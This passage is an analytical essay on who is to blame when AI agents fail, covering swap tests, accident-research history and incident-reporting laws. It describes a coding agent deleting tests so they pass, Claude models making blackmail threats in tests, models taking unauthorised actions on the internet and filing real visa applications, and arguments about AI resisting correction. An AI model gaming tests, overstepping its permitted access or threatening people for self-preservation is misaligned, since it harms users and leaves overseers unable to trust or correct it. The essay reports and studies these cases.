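| The prompt now forbids deleting tests | 50 | 30 | 38% |
| A differently trained model gets the original prompt | 5 | 75 | 94% |

Changing the model prevents many more failures than changing the prompt, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The careful prompt avoids between 8 and 52 failures per 1,000 runs, and the other model avoids between 58 and 92 (95% confidence intervals).

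The two shares add up to more than 130%, which is not a mistake. Many of the failures need both a loose request and a model with a tendency to delete tests, so changing either one would prevent them, and they count towards both shares. If neither change causes failures of its own, the number that either change would have prevented is at least

30 + 75 − 80 = 25

and at most 30. A jury's percentages have to add up to 100, so a jury would have to divide the blame for those 25 to 30 failures by some other standard, such as who could more reasonably have prevented them. The swap test can inform that decision but can't make it.

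The result also depends on which prompt or model the testers swap in. A different careful prompt might have avoided 60 failures, or none. A model that refused every task would never delete a test, so the testers must also count how often each model repairs the program. It would be unfair to compare ordinary users' prompts with one that only an expert would think to write. ISMP Canada handled the equivalent problem well by testing working nurses.

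Even a fair test would not settle whether the system's objective was at fault. The original model's training may have led it to pursue passing tests rather than working programs, which would be misalignment. But the other model might delete fewer tests because it is better at repairing programs and seldom gets stuck. Testers could separate these explanations by giving both models faults they can easily repair. If the original model still deleted tests, lack of skill would be a poor explanation.

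Preventing the agent from altering the test files would stop the deletions, but an agent whose objective is to pass the tests could still write a program that gives the right answers only for the inputs in those tests. An interlock prevents one dangerous act, but a system with the wrong objective may find another way to the same result.

Real comparisons of this kind are still rough. Claude models made blackmail threats in tests, which Anthropic attributes to online text in their training data that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says newer models no longer do this, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This resembles swapping the model, but the newer models presumably differ in many other ways, and Anthropic evaluated its own fix.

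A second case offers a rough comparison without the operator's mistake. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, a misconfiguration had let Claude models reach the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where the institute had deliberately given it access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain those actions. But this was one incident in a different test, and in both cases the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to TechRadar, the testers in the July cases had also told the models that they were in an offline simulation, so the misconfiguration is a better explanation for those break-ins.

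### Misuse, accident or structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, would find even a good swap test too narrow. They object to sorting AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories tend to focus on the last step before the harm, so the usual remedies are to restrain the user or improve the engineering. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want people to also consider structure, meaning the incentives and competition that made the last step likely.

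Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its automatic braking was off. Technical commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but later investigations found that it had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that a jerky ride would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. A better camera or a more attentive driver might have saved the pedestrian, but neither would have reduced the pressure that led the engineers to accept the risk.

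A swap test of the coding agent would likewise show whether the prompt or the training mattered more, but not why the company chose that training or released the model. Structural explanations can leave nobody answerable. Competition may explain why Uber's engineers turned off the brake, but they still turned it off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend regulation and liability to change the incentives, rather than using structure as an excuse.

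Others argue that blaming the user is often right. Some users intend harm, and others work hard to get around a model's safeguards. The user may also be the only person who knows what is at stake in a task. In the invented example, a more careful prompt would have avoided more than a third of the failures with almost no extra effort. The record of unintended acceleration also supports this view. A company that never blamed users would sometimes be concealing their responsibility for harm.

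The argument weakens as agents do more of the work. A user can read a paragraph that a chatbot writes, but sees only a small part of what an agent does during a job lasting several hours. The agent's user is in much the same position as the pilots who had to take over from an autopilot.

### Is the AI itself the hazard?

Kroll and colleagues apply the old lessons to AI more directly than anyone else cited here. They argue that designers often leave difficult decisions to operators and then blame bad outcomes on misuse. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that could harm the patient, the nurse assigned to check its advice is blamed for not catching the error. They propose treating safety as a property of the whole system, including the company, its deadlines and the people who use the product. They want developers to keep records that trace a system's behaviour to particular decisions.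 They also want critics inside the company to have the power to stop a release.

They also reject treating AI itself as the disaster. They argue that talk of hypothetical future systems draws attention away from people AI harms now and leaves out decades of accident research. They see alignment as an improvement to one component, like a stronger bolt, and point out that safe components can still make an unsafe system.

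Their practical advice is mostly good, although they can be too kind to operators. They write that the Chernobyl investigation found no departure from procedure, but in 1992 INSAG still criticised the staff for running the test at the wrong power and letting the reactivity margin fall too low.

Alignment researchers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell focus on the system's objective. They argue that a system can achieve almost any objective more easily if it keeps running, gains resources and avoids interference, so a capable system with the wrong objective may work against the people trying to correct it. On this view, the same flaw becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable. An agent that deletes tests is a nuisance, but one that pursued the wrong objective while running a power grid could do irreversible damage.

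The evidence for this so far comes mostly from small incidents. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them. The model may have pursued its task past a boundary, or it may just have failed to tell the real form from the practice one. Either way, the incident does not establish that a more capable model would resist correction.

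The two camps disagree mainly about whether controls outside the model will keep working as models improve. Kroll and colleagues expect such controls to provide much of the protection. But unlike the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*, one of their main examples, AI agents can look for a way around the other parts of a system. American agencies now advise developers to assume, when designing controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. That makes it hard to treat the model as an ordinary component, even if ordinary management failures cause most of the harm today.

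Copies of a model share its flaws, so a fault that appears in one task in a million will produce about 100 failures a day if the model does 100 million tasks daily. This should make the pattern easier to spot than it was with eleven Therac-25s. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also repair every copy at once, whereas GM had to replace its switches car by car. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites researchers in Toronto who showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

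The older industries had time to learn because no single accident destroyed them or the society around them. If a future AI failure were far larger, or if many copies of a system failed at once, regulators could not safely wait for a second case to reveal a defect, as they did with the 737 MAX. Nobody knows how likely such a failure is, and the historical record can't settle the question because it contains only disasters that left people able to investigate them.

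### What developers must report

Incident reporting could pool cases before the harm becomes severe. California has required these reports from developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

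The threshold is high enough that the attack on Hugging Face did not reach it, according to California officials cited by GovAI. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that the state's public records law will not cover the reports. Regulators could therefore pool cases that other victims would never hear about. Illinois has set the same deadline and will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. There is no equivalent federal law, although Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*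 describes a bill that would require reports within seven days.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues against writing new laws for each technology. He thinks lawmakers are bad at predicting how a technology will develop, large companies end up shaping the rules, and the general law on injuries, contracts and crime can already deal with AI. The general law did eventually expose the defect in GM's switch, but only after years of deaths, and judges sealed the evidence about Remington's rifles for decades. A duty to report incidents leaves the general law in place and gives courts more evidence.

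Candour is harder to secure because a useful report explains what failed and what the engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. American pilots get limited protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes. GovAI recommends trying something similar for AI developers and extending the reporting rules to near misses.

In October 2026 NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary guidance that addresses how to distinguish a user's actions from a system's. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break the limits its operator has set, whether or not the operator spelled them out. Exploiting a weakness left by human error still counts, so a developer can't dismiss a break-in as operator error because a test was misconfigured. However, the guidance treats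 an action as instructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. A model that obeys strangers' hidden commands may well have a design defect, and under this rule the evidence could be recorded as the attacker's misconduct instead. Deleting tests would be uninstructed, since the programmer asked only for the tests to pass. But it would count as a control incident only if the developer decided that the deletion was significant and broke an unstated limit.
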